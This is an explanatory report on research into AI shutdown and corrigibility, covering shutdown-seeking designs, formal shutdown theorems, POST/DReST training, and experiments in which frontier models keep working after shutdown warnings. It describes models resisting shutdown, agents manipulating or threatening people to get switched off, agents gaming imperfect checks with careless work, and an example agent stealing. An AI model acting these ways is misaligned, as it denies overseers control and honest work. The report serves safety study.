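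The second claimed benefit is that the AI wouldn't keep working to secure a goal it had already reached, as Soares's broom does with its cauldron. Goldstein and Robinson call this behaviour entrenchment. An AI that has shut down can do nothing more. It also can't easily be wrong about having shut down, because it would have to exist to hold the belief.

An AI might still entrench itself by disempowering humanity before it tries to shut down, in case a failed attempt left it no further chance. Goldstein and Robinson think this is unlikely because people might block the AI while it was seizing power, so simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. If people noticed the plan, they could also let the AI shut down at once.

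Finally, the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. If the AI needed a dangerous ability to get past the barriers to shutting itself down, it would use that ability to shut down as soon as it acquired it, and people wouldn't have to keep testing for it. This seems to give the AI an extra reason to acquire dangerous abilities, but Goldstein and Robinson doubt that its reason is stronger than other AIs', because such abilities help with most goals. They add that this AI would use them only to shut itself down.

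Goldstein and Robinson's draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, posted in May 2023, suggested another answer, which was to give the AI a goal it could satisfy either by never developing the dangerous ability or by shutting down. This would remove the AI's reason to acquire the ability, but apparently also its reason to work. An AI without the ability would already have satisfied its goal, so it would gain nothing by working to earn its shutdown.

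### Would such an AI manipulate people?

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares and three co-authors warned that agents that value shutdown would manipulate people into shutting them down, and preferred agents that are indifferent to shutdown. In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would just be off and people could start again with another.

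Several forum commenters answered that the harm would come before the shutdown. One argued that, for most tasks people would want from a very capable AI, failing catastrophically is far easier than succeeding, and either would get the AI shut down. Another thought the AI would have reason to carry out its threats as well as make them, as long as it could do more damage by continuing to run.

Not everyone thought this risk was unique to shutdown-seeking AIs. One commenter suggested that people commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. A critic replied that an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staple factory risks being switched off, which would end its staple-making. An AI that makes the same threat to get itself shut down doesn't face that risk, because switching it off gives it what it wants.

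Goldstein and Robinson gave a fuller answer in the published paper. The worry could be that manipulation would harm people, or that people would shut the AI down so often that it was useless. They treat both as signs of badly designed barriers, which people can correct after each failure. Suppose an AI that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself turned off. People could respond to the next version's misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", cutting its computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. The AI might then judge that producing the cute pictures is a better way to get shut down. They argue that the objection is decisive only if nobody can design adequate barriers, and they are open to that possibility for superintelligent AI.

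This is a good answer for failures like the disturbing pictures, which people can notice and survive. It is a weaker answer to the commenters' example, because an AI that does catastrophic damage on its first attempt may leave nobody able to correct the barriers.

Goldstein and Robinson also treat manipulation as a safety tax, since people lose the use of the AI each time it manipulates them into shutting it down. To avoid this, they suggest that developers build shutdown-seeking AIs first, use them to test the development process, and later deploy AIs with other goals, which would have no tripwire.

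A commenter on Zhang's post argued that withholding shutdown until the AI has done its work is a kind of threat, and that a clever AI might respond by refusing to work. An AI that would rather not exist has reason to be the sort that never works under such terms, because nobody would bother to create one. Zhang replied that the AI would also want to do the task for its own sake, though less than it wanted to shut down, and that a developer might be able to make it value having been created. The commenter thought a developer with that much control over an AI's goals could solve the original problem directly.

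Another commenter objected on moral grounds to creating a mind that wishes not to exist, because this might be like creating someone in constant, extreme suffering. Zhang agreed that this was a potential concern and added it to the post.

### What counts as shutting down

Gwern, who writes about AI, asked on the forum what it would mean for an agent built from many calls to a language model to shut "itself" off. It could mean ending one calculation, stopping the surrounding program, or erasing every copy of the model, perhaps including retrained versions. Goldstein replied that an agent with human-level general intelligence would have some representation of what counts as itself. He suggested that for agents with a written memory, shutdown could mean no longer adding to it. Gwern objected that such an agent could store the same text elsewhere and keep acting.

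Whether the bargain can work depends on what counts as shutdown. If the end of a single run counts, no barrier can stop a language-model agent from shutting itself down when it can end its run by declaring the task done. If only the deletion of every copy counts, a user who promises to end one run isn't offering anything that meets the agent's goal. Another commenter noted that an AI able to rewrite its own code could replace itself with a program that does nothing, or might commit itself to doing nothing.

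Gwern also doubted that a model trained to press a shutdown button in a simple simulated world would press one anywhere else, since it would have no reason to look for one. Goldstein answered that people can give language agents the goal in plain English, without training them on a reward for shutdown. That avoids the need for a button in training, but the model may still not pursue the goal as stated.

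Because shutdown might not last, commenters worried that an AI that wanted to stay off for good would make sure nobody could restart it, perhaps by starting a nuclear war. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it was off. They expect less of this from an AI that seeks permanent shutdown, but their argument that a plain attempt at shutdown is more reliable assumes that the AI worries more about being blocked than about being restarted.

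Another dispute was about AIs that build other AIs. A shutdown-seeking AI might create helpers to finish its task sooner, and the helpers might not share its goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to face the same problems controlling its helpers that people face controlling AI, and therefore to give them the same safe goal. Gwern pointed out that the original goal concerns only the AI that has it. This seems right, because once that AI is off, a dangerous helper affects that goal only if it could turn the AI back on.

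### Shutdown first and useful work second

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, treats the wish for shutdown as a failsafe in case an AI turns out more powerful than its developers expected. He describes two ways to combine this wish with useful work. The developer can make shutdown the AI's primary goal and the work a secondary goal, which it pursues if it can't shut itself down. Or the developer can make shutdown the only goal and promise it to the AI in return for doing a reasonable job, as Goldstein and Robinson do. Either way, a weak AI works and a sufficiently capable one shuts itself down. Conitzer would contain the AI so that it could use any worrying ability to reach an off switch quickly, before it could affect the outside world.

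If people promise shutdown in return for work, the AI does as much work as the deal requires. If work is only a secondary goal, it brings the AI no closer to shutdown, so how hard the AI works depends on what that goal is. An AI whose secondary goal is to make as many scientific discoveries as possible might work very hard as long as it saw no way to get itself shut down. The developer could then strengthen the AI's desire for shutdown without making it work less hard, provided the AI had stopped looking for ways to shut down.

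Conitzer worries that the AI could spend all its time trying to shut itself down and get little done, which might discourage companies from using the design. He finds this conceivable if somebody applied the idea in a straightforward way to one of today's language models. But he expects that developers could set things up so that the AI's best choice, after a short search, was to give up and work, at least for a good while. That may be hard if shutdown takes strict priority, because even a tiny chance of shutdown would then outrank any amount of useful work, and the AI should keep searching as long as any chance remained.

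His other doubts mostly concern how and when the AI would stop:

- **Ungraceful shutdown.** The AI might end itself by destroying a great deal else, or might first create other powerful AIs to make sure that it had succeeded. Conitzer would ask for a quick and graceful shutdown, but admits that this is hard to specify precisely.
- **Delay.** An AI that could already shut itself down might wait while it changed the world to make its plan safer or prepared backup plans.
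- **Dependence.** People might come to rely on an AI that had failed to reach its off switch for years, until one day it succeeded. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI either finds immediately or never finds. Such exits should also limit wasted effort, because an AI that had failed once would have little reason to try again.
- **Training to finish everything.** An AI whose earlier training taught it to complete all the objectives it receives might postpone shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible, even if its instructions told it to shut down quickly.

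In the last of these, effort affects stopping. Developers who train an AI to be thorough could make it slower to stop, even if they don't change its instruction to stop. Conitzer also attempts an informal proof that the design would keep people from creating a dangerous AI. The proof assumes, among other things, that a sufficiently able AI will press the button immediately, so it doesn't rule out this kind of delay.

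People might also undermine the failsafe. If an AI kept shutting itself down before finishing a job, its developers might restart it each time with shutdown a little harder to achieve. They would get more work out of it but gradually remove the protection.

### How the wish to end affects effort

The same goal of being shut down can lead an agent to do no work, careless work or thorough work, depending on what it has to do to reach that goal. Neither Conitzer nor Goldstein and Robinson report an experiment. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate an agent whose only goal is to shut down as soon as possible. The goal Conitzer describes includes shutting down quickly, while the one Goldstein and Robinson state doesn't mention speed.

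**When shutdown is freely available**, the agent presses the button and does no work. Goldstein and Robinson accept this result for a very capable AI, and regard it as a sign that people aren't yet good enough at designing barriers to shutdown. Simple game-playing programs have found similar ways to avoid playing. Slime Mold Time Mold repeats examples from a list by DeepMind's safety researchers, including a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing and a copy of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it.

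If the agent only suspects that there is a free exit, it has to decide how long to search. Suppose honest work would earn shutdown in 10 steps, and the agent puts the chance that an exit exists at 80%. If there is one, each step of searching finds it with probability 0.2. A step of searching costs one step and may save 10, so it is worth taking while

0.2 × (current chance that an exit exists) × 10 > 1,

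that is, while the agent thinks an exit more likely than not. Each failure lowers that chance, and after seven failures it is about 46%, so the agent gives up and starts work. For a job of 100 steps, it would search for up to 20. This agrees with Conitzer's expectation that an agent can have good reason to give up searching, but longer jobs make for longer searches. An observer who counted all 17 steps of the shorter run would overestimate the effort that went into the task.

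**Shutdown depends on true completion.** If the agent is shut down only when it has actually finished the job, carelessness doesn't help it. The agent looks for the quickest way to finish, and may work more intensely in each step if that saves enough steps, as in the choice between slow and fast modes. It also stops as soon as the job meets the required standard, so people who promise shutdown for a reasonable job should expect no more than that. If the job is impossible, the agent can't get shut down by finishing it, so any other route to shutdown becomes more attractive, including the operator's death in the Meeseeks example.

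**Shutdown depends on an imperfect check.** In practice, people or programs have to judge whether the work is complete, and they make mistakes. Suppose an honest attempt takes 10 steps and passes the check 95% of the time, while a careless attempt takes 2 steps and passes 60% of the time. The agent has to redo rejected work from the beginning, and each attempt has the same chance of passing as the last. On average,

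expected steps to shutdown = (steps per attempt) / (chance of passing).

Honest work takes an average of 10 / 0.95 ≈ 10.5 steps to pass, and careless work takes 2 / 0.6 ≈ 3.3. The agent therefore does careless work and reaches shutdown in less than a third of the steps. Careless work remains faster until its chance of passing falls to 2 × 0.95 / 10 = 19%.

| Careless attempts that pass | Expected steps, careless work | Expected steps, honest work | Faster route |
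|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 10.5 | Careless |
| 30% | 6.7 | 10.5 | Careless |
| 19% | 10.5 | 10.5 | Equal |
| 10% | 20 | 10.5 | Honest |

The agent would still gain by being careless even if a check caught 70% of careless work. Longer jobs need a stricter check. If honest work took 100 steps and a careless imitation still took 2, the check would have to pass fewer than 1.9% of the imitations to remove that gain.

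The operator could instead make each rejection expensive. Suppose the agent has to wait before it can try again. The average wait adds to the cost of every attempt:

expected steps = (steps per attempt + chance of rejection × wait) / (chance of passing).

With a wait of 12 steps, honest work takes about 11.2 steps and careless work about 11.3, so honest work is slightly faster even though the check hasn't improved. The wait changes the agent's choice because careless work triggers it far more often. Goldstein and Robinson's slow shutdown could have this effect if operators used it after each rejection, since an agent that is almost off still hasn't reached its goal.

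Their general principle is that people have to arrange the barriers so that the agent gets less from misbehaving than from doing what people want. They apply this principle to manipulation and don't discuss careless work that passes inspection. Conitzer discusses time lost looking for exits. This report extends these arguments by distinguishing true completion from passing an imperfect check, and by adding calculations about the difference.

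The preference for careless work also depends on the agent wanting to be shut down soon. An agent that wants to be shut down eventually, but doesn't mind when, has no reason to prefer 3.3 steps to 10.5. If it can try as often as it likes, it is indifferent between careless and honest work, because both eventually lead to shutdown. If it has only one attempt, it prefers honest work, because a 95% chance of shutdown is better than 60%. It might then keep checking its work long after the 10 steps, delaying shutdown to raise its chance from 95% to 96% and then to 97%.

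## Agents trained not to care when they are stopped

An agent that wants to be shut down may work carelessly or try to get itself shut down, while one that wants to keep running has a reason to resist its operator. A safer agent might do its job well and have no preference about when someone stops it. This is hard to build because an agent that cares about results usually ends up caring how long it runs.

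### Why indifference is fragile

Suppose an agent's task is to discover facts, and it is exactly indifferent between a short run that yields 3 facts and a long run that yields 4. If the long run yielded 5 instead, the agent would prefer it and might resist shutdown to get it. If the short run yielded 4 instead, the agent would prefer that one and might try to cause its own shutdown.

Thornley's 2024 paper on the shutdown problem proves the general result from three conditions:

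- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available (menu independence).
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z (transitivity).
- Given any two options, it either prefers one of them or values them exactly equally (completeness).

If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then by completeness it values them equally, so by transitivity it prefers anything better than one to the other as well. If short and long runs can each yield between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them.

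A companion theorem connects these preferences to action. It concerns a situation in which the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely, and in which its choice affects nothing else. As Thorstad sets it out, the theorem keeps menu independence and transitivity and adds four assumptions:

- A higher chance of the better of two outcomes is at least as good as a lower one.
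- Moving probability between outcomes that the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
- The agent predicts its own later choices and uses those predictions to judge what it can do now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

An agent will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference.

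In practice, tampering takes time and computing power, which might deter the agent. But Thornley also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later button press. Patience here means accepting less now to get more later, which an agent needs for any long job. The patience that makes an agent work hard therefore also makes it harder to stop. For example, an agent willing to spend three dull steps preparing for a payoff at the tenth step has the same reason to spend three steps making sure it reaches the tenth.

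Soares and his co-authors proved an earlier theorem of this kind in *Corrigibility*. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes the balance that both results require as a knife edge. The theorems also help designers look for a solution, because an agent that never interferes with its shutdown button must violate at least one of their assumptions.

### Three ways to remove the reason to resist

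**Utility indifference** compensates the agent for being stopped. Armstrong, who also wrote the argument about satisficers, proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility:

utility if nobody presses the button = U_N
utility if somebody presses it = U_S + θ
θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

U_N measures how well normal work goes, U_S measures how well the agent carries out its shutdown, and E stands for the expected value. If the agent expects 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down, the compensation θ is 8. With a probability p of a press, its expected utility is

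(1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10.

The probability p drops out, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. The agent works just as hard as it would if nobody could stop it.

The theorems don't apply to utility indifference because it violates menu independence, the assumption that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has. If the agent can only shut down or keep running for a utility of 1, it is indifferent between the two. If it can also keep running for a utility of 2, its compensation for shutting down rises to 2, so it now prefers shutting down to the option worth 1.

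When p disappears, the agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which causes problems. It has no reason to spend effort repairing the button if it breaks, and it will start projects that somebody will almost certainly interrupt. Given a choice between a reward of 1 today and a reward of 3 tomorrow, it picks the 3 even if it is 99% sure that its operator will stop it overnight.

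The agent may also gain by arranging when somebody presses the button, which Soares and his co-authors called managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether normal work is worth 0 or 10, for an average of 5. If the agent can arrange for somebody to press the button whenever the toss goes badly, then normal work is worth 10 whenever nobody presses it, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent doubles its expected utility without doing any more work. Finally, Armstrong's proposal specifies a utility function but offers no way to train a network to have it.

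**Safe interruptibility** concerns what an agent learns when people interrupt it during training. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong introduced the idea in 2016. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, mention two suitable learning rules, Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA. Both rules keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. Leaving out discounting, they move the estimate towards

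Q-learning: reward + value of the best next action
ordinary SARSA: reward + value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a corridor for 10 points or by a longer route for 7. Half the time, an operator interrupts it in the corridor and makes it turn back, and it scores nothing. Q-learning still values entering the corridor at 10, because its update uses the value of the best next action, which is to carry on. Ordinary SARSA values it at 5, because it averages over the actions the robot actually took, so the robot learns to take the longer route and avoid its operator. The modified version of SARSA removes this bias by using the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

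Interruptions then leave the robot's effort unchanged, but only if the training algorithm treats an interruption as an action that somebody forced on the robot. If the algorithm records that the run ended with no further reward, Q-learning also lowers the value it assigns to the corridor. Language-model agents usually learn by other methods, which score whole attempts and don't have this protection by default.

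In **the off-switch game**, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a stop order gives an agent useful information because the agent isn't sure what people want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a well-informed person will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that its plan is good, and disappears once it is certain. The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2025 that an agent may not value learning at all, and that one that does may still doubt that a person's decision will reveal what people really prefer.

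### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. He would train agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs that are equally long.
2. It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and has no preference between them if it picks at random.

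Such an agent might prefer a long run with 4 coins to a long run with 2, yet choose at random between either of them and a short run with 1 coin. No single scale of value can represent this, because the short run would have to be equal in value to both long runs, even though the agent prefers one of them to the other. Because the agent has gaps in its preferences, its lack of preference between long and short runs doesn't depend on finely balanced rewards. Raising the long run to 100 coins still doesn't make the agent prefer it to the short one.

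The second condition applies only to length, so the designer can still choose what the agent prefers among equally long runs, such as more coins, fewer mistakes or more thorough checking. At least in theory, POST separates when the agent stops from how hard it works until then.

An agent with gaps in its preferences may accept trades that leave it paying for something it could have had for free, which might lead a clever agent to fill the gaps. Thornley replies that the agent can instead avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

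### A reward for varying the length

To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before. In the i-th run of the series, collecting a coin of value c brings

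reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m).

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of this length.

The first factor lowers the reward for lengths that the agent has chosen more often than average and raises it for the others. With two lengths and λ = 0.8, it takes these values:

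| Earlier runs in the series | Multiplier for a short run | Multiplier for a long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One short | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Three short | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Two short, two long | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent with a memory could alternate between short and long. Without one, the best it can do is choose at random.

Dividing by m removes the usual reason to prefer a long run, because collecting 1 coin out of a possible 1 brings as much reward as collecting 4 out of 4. But an agent that collects only half of what it could gets half the reward, whatever the length or multiplier. Unlike a penalty for each step, DReST never makes it worthwhile to leave a coin behind to finish sooner.

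Two scores measure how well the training has worked. The Neutrality score is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length).

With two lengths, it runs from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 bit for an even split. The Usefulness score is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

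Usefulness = Σ Pr(length) × (expected coins at that length / most coins possible at that length).

The next table shows both scores for an environment where the agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and at most 4 in a long run.

| Behaviour | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long, takes every coin | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Long 90% of the time, takes every coin | 0.47 | 1 | 3.7 |
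| Even split, takes every coin | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always long, takes three coins of four | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Even split, takes half the coins | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

An agent that splits its runs evenly between short and long, and takes every coin it can in each, gets the maximum on both scores but averages 2.5 coins when it could have collected 4. An agent that always takes the long run and misses one coin collects more but scores lower on both.

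### What the training achieved

The first DReST experiments used agents that stored a separate entry for each situation, which doesn't scale beyond small problems. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks instead. Their agents moved up, down, left or right in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares, collecting coins until they shut down after a fixed number of moves. Each map had a button that postponed the shutdown, so an agent chose how long it ran by pressing the button or leaving it alone.

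The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million moves each. Some agents received the DReST reward, in series of 32 runs, and others a default reward equal to the value of the coins. On maps that the agents hadn't seen in training, the average scores over five repetitions were:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
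| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher Usefulness of the DReST agents surprised Cullen and colleagues. Default agents did better on the maps they had trained on, but their performance dropped more on new ones. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting their training maps too closely. They had worried that playing every map 32 times would slow learning, but the DReST agents overtook the default agents on new maps within 10 million moves.

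An agent can score higher on Usefulness and still collect fewer coins. If every map offered 1 coin in a short run and 4 in a long one, a default agent that always took the long run and collected 66.7% of the available coins would average 2.7 coins per run. A DReST agent that split its runs evenly between short and long and collected 74.2% would average 1.9. The DReST agents made better use of the time they had, but their average would be lower because half their runs would be short.

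The same paper reports a test on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Each question described a map in words and offered five options, such as pressing the button and taking the more valuable coin. On 1,000 test questions, a model fine-tuned on the default reward chose the best long run every time. One fine-tuned with DReST chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. Neither ever chose a worse coin, so both had perfect Usefulness, though the DReST model took considerably longer to reach that in training.

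Cullen and colleagues then gave the models 100 scenarios in which they could avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The default model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. Since 47% is about what a coin toss would produce, the training may only have taught the model to pick at random.

A later version of the paper, posted on LessWrong as *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice* (2026), tests for this. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 questions about 40 kinds of task. Both models then chose long runs about half the time on new kinds of task and almost never picked the worse run of either length. The researchers then wrote 500 questions in which a model could sacrifice some of its score to make a longer run more likely. This sacrifice always raised the overall expected score but lowered the score at each possible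 length.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Random choices alone would have moved these averages towards 0.5. Qwen's average fell below 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it, so the models had learned something about when to leave shutdown alone. Their learning was imperfect, because an agent that never gave anything up to influence shutdown would have scored zero.

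In one set of control questions, influencing shutdown raised the score at every length, so nothing in Thornley's theory discouraged it. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown, as it should have, but Llama had become less likely to do so, giving up score when POST didn't require it. This suggests that training aimed at the length of a run can unintentionally affect performance within it.

These are small models making single choices from a list. The experiments measure whether a model recognises the better result, but don't test whether it would work to achieve it over hundreds of steps. The researchers plan to try DReST on agents that operate computers.

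### From random choices to reliable ones

A deployed agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent wouldn't do this, because it would never face a choice between a run that is certainly short and one that is certainly long. Someone might stop it at any moment, whatever it does, so every run length remains possible and the agent's actions can only change how likely each one is.

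Thornley then argues that competent agents don't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference among them. For example, someone who is happy with every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the owner to favour pistachio. A POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, so by this argument it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. Unlike the Neutrality score, it implies a definite choice whenever one option is better, or at least no worse, at every length.

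His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and sees that people want to shut it down. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip.

| Action | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent always allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip at either length. The neutral agent does this even though its goal is bad, so Thornley presents POST as a line of defence for when developers fail to give an agent the right goals.

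The argument assumes that resisting shutdown takes resources the agent could use for something else. Thornley expects this almost always to be true, since time spent resisting can't be spent making paperclips. He allows that an agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Having several ways to shut the agent down would deal with that. Neutral agents can also manage the news by building a robot in advance that will resist on their behalf if things go well, though Thornley thinks the resources this takes will usually deter them.

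Neutrality alone doesn't tell an agent whether to invest. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first choice is better if the run is short and the second if it is long. To settle such cases, Thornley adds further conditions and derives Neutrality+. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility ranks actions by

Σ Pr(length | action) × utility at that length,

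while an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks them by

Σ utility at that length.

In the example, taking the money now leaves $1 in the account at either length, for a sum of 2. Investing leaves $0 at one length and $3 at the other, for a sum of 3, so the agent invests. Developers can give some lengths more weight than others by rescaling the agent's utility at each length. The agent then acts as if it had fixed beliefs about how long it will run and couldn't change them.

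Thornley argues that such agents would be useful by comparing them with people. Someone who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment would still work, save money and make plans, but wouldn't try to protect themselves from death. By this reasoning, the agent would work hard at its task but make no effort to avoid being stopped.

Fixed weights can make the agent waste effort, because they stay the same even when an operator announces that a stop after the next step is almost certain. With equal weights and a 99% chance of a stop, the agent would still invest for an expected 3 cents instead of taking a dollar. Thornley criticises utility indifference for the same kind of waste. A developer can reduce the waste by choosing weights that match how long runs usually last, but that won't help when a particular run is unusual.

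Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and either way it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. The agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. On average, the user ends up with $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, after which they can train it to value honesty directly.

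The agent still protects itself from damage, because the length of a run is the time until a shutdown signal arrives. A robot that collects rubbish will wait for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car would leave it useless for the rest of the run without making the run shorter. Similarly, if an agent stops working early and sits idle until the signal comes, its run is as long as if it had kept working, so its preferences between equally long runs still count against quitting. But if developers treated the run as over when the agent announced it was done, POST would require the agent to have no preference between quitting early and finishing the job.

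### Is the lost performance worth it?

Thorstad illustrates why he considers POST's safety tax high by comparing a POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they are better off having kept the money. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent collects every coin it can at each length but overlooks that pressing the button would give it time to collect more.

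In the example with 1 coin and 4 coins, the tax is 1.5 coins per run. Thorstad points out that the tax can grow without limit, because the agent keeps splitting its choices however many coins the longer run offers. The loss is always less than half of the available coins when the agent chooses between two lengths, but it can approach all of them when there are more lengths.

Thornley had already considered a similar objection, about a man who demands $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing looks better because it saves $10 whether or not the windscreen ends up broken, yet paying makes sense because it protects the windscreen. He answers that paying makes sense for people because they would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the $10 and lose it. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake. This shows that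 the agent is consistent, but its user still doesn't get the coins.

A better reply is that the loss is intended. Cullen's group concedes in the later version that average coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. But an agent can only do well by that measure if it reliably prefers the longer run, and that preference might lead a more capable agent to resist shutdown. The training reduces effort to prolong the run but, at least in theory, not effort within the run, which improved slightly in the gridworlds.

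Thornley also expects a deployed agent to behave differently from the one in the coin example, which tosses a coin between a short run and a long one. The deployed agent would refuse to pay for more time, even if a dollar spent on an extension would probably earn its user another hundred. A user who wanted the hundred dollars could grant the extension. The agent would therefore lose the least usefulness where people set the length of the run, and the most where they rely on it to secure the time it needs.

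Thorstad also questions whether an agent needs to be neutral at all. Thornley's theorem about the button describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An agent could prefer a longer run in general but a shorter one once somebody asks it to stop, like the dog that drops its find when told to. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, it also treats tampering with the button after a request differently from tampering without one, so it no longer meets the assumption that only the consequences matter. Such an agent could take all 4 coins when nobody objected and still stop when told.

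Whether this is the better design depends on how reliably developers can train it. Thornley doubts that they can do so reliably, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by pleasing the user isn't. Run length, by contrast, is easy to observe and so easy to reward correctly. Thorstad responds that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe. The most direct test would compare how well POST and its alternatives hold up in situations unlike those in training, but Cullen and colleagues leave that to future work.

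## How current agents respond to stop requests in the middle of a task

People often try to stop an AI agent by sending it a message, and the agent may disobey because it is set on finishing the job. Researchers can test this explanation. If it is right, agents should disobey more often while work remains than after they have finished it, more often near the end of a task than earlier in it, and less often when nobody wants the result any more.

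### The maths-problem experiments

The best-known early test appears in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published in a journal in 2026. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

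OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over everything else.

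Thorstad warns against reading too much into these figures. They come from a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and when models were told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda blame unclear instructions for models' failure to shut down. They rebuilt the maths test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed what the model was told about shutdown. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to execute the command that would shut it down.

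| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the first message | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but asked to shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The lowest one overstates resistance because it counts attempts to submit answers early as non-compliance. Gemini also failed some runs by doing nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. When the researchers gave shutdown priority, they therefore also explained how to comply, so the rise from 84% to 100% reflects both changes.

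The result for finished work fits the idea that Gemini failed to comply because its task was unfinished. The comparison is imperfect, since in that case Gemini was told to shut down rather than warned about what its next command would do. But whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or at least keep its progress.

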